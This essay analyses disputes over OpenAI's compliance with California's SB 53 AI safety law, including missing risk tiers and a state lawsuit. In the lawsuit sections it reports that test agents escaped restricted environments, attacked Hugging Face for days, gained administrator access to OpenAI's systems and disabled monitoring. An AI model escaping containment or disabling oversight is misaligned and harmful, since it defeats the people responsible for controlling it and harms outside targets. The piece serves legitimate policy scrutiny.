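OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which describes how OpenAI rates and handles dangerous abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

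OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had tried to clarify the rule by writing that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability.

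If OpenAI did release the model without the safeguards, whether it broke its framework depends on both the wording and the model.

| | The model has long-range autonomy | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI's reading | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI has to be right about both, while the Midas Project needs to be right about only one.

Clearer writing could have prevented the argument over the wording. OpenAI could have written "We apply these safeguards to every model rated high for cybersecurity", or added "if it can also work independently for extended periods". It could also have asked ten readers whether a model with high cyber risk and little autonomy needed the safeguards. Their answers would probably have differed, showing the company that it needed to rewrite the rule.

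The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he didn't find the original wording ambiguous. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish and justify any material change to the rule within 30 days, but this duty didn't cover an explanation of what the rule had always meant. Emails or meeting notes from before the release could show how OpenAI's staff had understood the rule, but outsiders don't have them.

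Clearer writing couldn't have settled the argument about the model. OpenAI's spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, which test related abilities in place of the one in question. Internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so the statement could be true even if the model had the ability and needed the safeguards.

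The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason for doubt, but a model can lead a benchmark without being able to work alone for long. OpenAI would have made the dispute easier to settle by putting a number on "extended periods". For example, it could have defined long-range autonomy as completing at least half of a set of projects that take a skilled engineer a week. Outsiders with the model and the projects could then have checked whether the model met that standard.

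In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same gap. The framework's highest tier for loss of control describes a model that can work autonomously for "extended, sustained periods of time", again without a number. OpenAI also wrote there that it had sometimes treated models as reaching a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. The same caution would have favored applying the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, unless OpenAI thought its proxy tests were good enough to rule out long-range autonomy.

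The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because, as he described it, SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and communicate honestly about it.

### Astra and the missing risk tiers

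OpenAI identifies its Frontier Governance Framework as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its risk tiers are numbered one to three.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI hadn't published risk tiers for any of its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

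OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had rated the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest cyber rating, Critical. It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no rating for loss of control. The objection is mostly right, although OpenAI does rate models for AI self-improvement, which the newer framework treats as one source of that risk.

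According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report on the dispute, the Astra card discusses whether people can control the model and describes a system that monitors for misaligned behavior in real time. The Midas Project complains that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether these safeguards match the model's risk tier.

OpenAI's commitment to publish the tiers is weaker than the accusation suggests. The company wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also said it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but didn't specify that these would include the tier. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The framework doesn't list the safeguards that each tier requires. OpenAI says it tailors them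 to the model "as appropriate", so publishing Astra's tier wouldn't let a reader check whether the model had the right safeguards.

The Midas Project has a better argument under SB 53 itself. A large developer's transparency report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to summarize the result, whatever it had promised in its framework to publish. If it didn't assess Astra for this risk, it would have to explain why an assessment wasn't appropriate or practicable for a model released only weeks after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The public can't tell whether OpenAI did the assessment.

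OpenAI could reply that the Astra card's discussion of control is the summary. The law doesn't define "summary", so a court would have to decide how much detail is enough. The same reasoning wouldn't help with harmful manipulation, which falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September. On September 9, it added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", according to OpenAI's change log. The warning helps readers interpret the tests but doesn't assign a risk tier.

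### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California brought its case against OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, but not under SB 53's disclosure rules. State officials had concluded that the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead.

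When Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his investigation of OpenAI, he said he was also watching whether the wider industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report, Bonta already had an agreement with OpenAI from a year earlier, when he helped clear its restructuring on the condition that it met certain security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

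California Attorney General Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "unlawful" can include breaches of other laws, so the state could still try to use an SB 53 violation as part of that claim.

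In the part of the case most relevant to system cards, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

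The state cites other incidents, including unauthorized access to foreign government databases and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

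The Unfair Competition Law suits the state's case better than SB 53 in some ways, because the state generally needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. Under SB 53, it would have had to connect a two-day hack that injured nobody to a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, or to a commitment in the company's framework.

However, the state is asking for only $2,500 from each defendant per violation, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each named defendant, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. It would be much larger if the court counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement.

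The court orders the state wants could matter more than the penalties. They would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions. He also promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After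 the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

OpenAI could cite other companies' problems to argue that its conduct was no worse than normal in the industry, but that wouldn't address the allegation that OpenAI told the public its testing was under strict control when it wasn't.

The case is still at an early stage, and no court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on it. On November 22, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

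### A reader, an interpreter and a subpoena

A small nonprofit made the Astra and GPT-5.3-Codex accusations, working largely from public documents. For Astra, it only had to compare the framework with three sets of system cards. This is a good reason to publish such documents even if few people read them. A standard checklist would make the comparison even easier, because a missing rating would show up as an empty line.

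In California, only a court could authoritatively interpret the wording that OpenAI and the Midas Project dispute, and a court can't rule on a framework until the Attorney General sues. A regulator could publish interpretations in weeks, and a company could ask for one before a release. New York's new office might be able to do this under its power to write rules, but SB 53 doesn't give any California agency that job.

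An investigator would need network logs, alerts and staff messages to establish whether OpenAI's statements about its testing were true, because neither careful reading nor a regulator's interpretation could settle that. OpenAI wrote in its May framework that "environments are continuously monitored" and that it runs models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning that outgoing connections are limited unless someone allows them. Two months later, agents reached the internet and attacked another company for more than two days. That casts doubt on both statements but doesn't prove either false. The connections might have been restricted until the agents got around the restrictions, and someone might have been monitoring the environment, but badly.

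Even a subpoena may not get a developer to disclose what it knows about incidents. The state complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* likewise reported that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Pretrial discovery, in which a court can order each side to hand over evidence, may show who is right.

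### Good faith

SB 53 makes an exception for statements that are both honest and reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so if OpenAI broke its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards, it wouldn't excuse the breach. It could protect the company's claim that it had complied. OpenAI could cite its proxy tests, internal experts and advisory group as evidence that it had reasonable grounds for that claim.

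Good faith wouldn't help with Astra's missing tiers, because they aren't statements. It could again help with OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" in its compliance, which is more an opinion about the law than a claim of fact.

If the state had applied SB 53 to the Hugging Face case, it would have mattered a great deal whether OpenAI "ignored" the warning signs or "missed" them. A company that missed them might honestly have believed that its testing was secure, though a court would still have to decide whether that belief was reasonable. A company that ignored them would find it hard to argue that its belief was honest or reasonable.

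A good-faith exception makes sense for predictions and hard judgments, because companies would otherwise say very little about risk. It is less appropriate for simple facts, such as whether a filter was running. A legislature could limit the exception to opinions and estimates, and hold companies strictly responsible for statements about which tests they ran and which safeguards they used.

### Who can bring a case

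Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53's disclosure rules. The Midas Project can publish its analysis and complain, but it can't ask a court to decide whether OpenAI broke its framework. Lawmakers dropped liability provisions from the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025), *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

The best argument for private lawsuits is that enforcement now depends on the Attorney General's office, which has many other responsibilities. The Attorney General may reasonably choose to pursue a cyberattack case instead of one about a missing risk tier. A watchdog group that had spent months studying one company's framework would be more likely to sue over the missing tier.

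The best argument against letting customers and competitors sue over system cards is that almost any long document contains sentences somebody could call misleading. If any of them could sue over a 300-page card, companies would have lawyers remove whatever the law didn't require. The most useful parts, such as descriptions of failed tests and disagreements among staff, would probably go first.

A formal right to complain could be a useful compromise. A watchdog would file a complaint with the state, the company would have 30 days to reply in public, and an official would then publish a short decision. In the Astra dispute, OpenAI would have had to state whether it had assigned a loss-of-control tier and, if it hadn't, explain why, which would have taken the company a few hours.

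### Why companies might promise less

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, and the disputes with the Midas Project strengthen it. The more precisely a company describes its safeguards, the more easily a watchdog can notice that one is missing.

OpenAI's May framework shows how a careful drafter can limit the risk. The table's second column shows what each phrase permits, and the third gives a possible replacement. The replacements, including their numbers, are invented.

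| OpenAI's wording | What it permits | A version that an outsider or auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Leaving a model unrated | "We rate every model before release and publish the ratings in its system card." |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Using no outside experts | "At least two outside organizations test each model for four weeks or more." |
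| Tailors safeguards to the model "as appropriate" | Choosing any safeguards | "Every Tier 3 model has all the safeguards on the list below." |
| "Restricted egress by default" | Exceptions of any number or kind | "No model under test can reach the internet unless a security officer approves it. We record every exception." |

The framework does include some firm commitments. For example, OpenAI promises to assess it at least once every 12 months and to publish justifications for material updates within 30 days, both of which SB 53 already requires.

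OpenAI's use of two frameworks could also reduce its legal exposure. The Midas Project based its February accusation on the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has since named the newer document as its framework for SB 53. It says it will use the Preparedness Framework partly for cases where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". If a court accepted that division, OpenAI could break a rule in the Preparedness Framework without breaking SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework. But OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so the state could argue that both are binding. A false statement about following either one could still be illegal.

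There is no evidence that OpenAI separated the documents for this reason. It also had to satisfy European rules, and it describes the newer framework as an attempt to apply parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations.

Companies' frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published the month before, scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. The study also found that without change logs and justifications, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company had adapted its framework for good reasons or weakened it. SB 53 now requires companies to publish those justifications.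 Scoring the current frameworks by the same criteria would show whether legal liability has made the commitments vaguer.

Companies also have reasons to be specific, since business customers may want firm commitments and a company with a vague framework will look worse in public rankings. But disclosure also carries legal risk. The Associated Press reported that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. Regulators could ease that concern by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly and fully.

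Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. If SB 53 had a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the stricter reading of its framework to GPT-5.3-Codex unless it had clarified the wording before the release. Such a rule could discourage vague wording, but companies could still protect themselves by promising very little. Preventing that would require the state to set minimum commitments, as Newsom's advisers have recommended.
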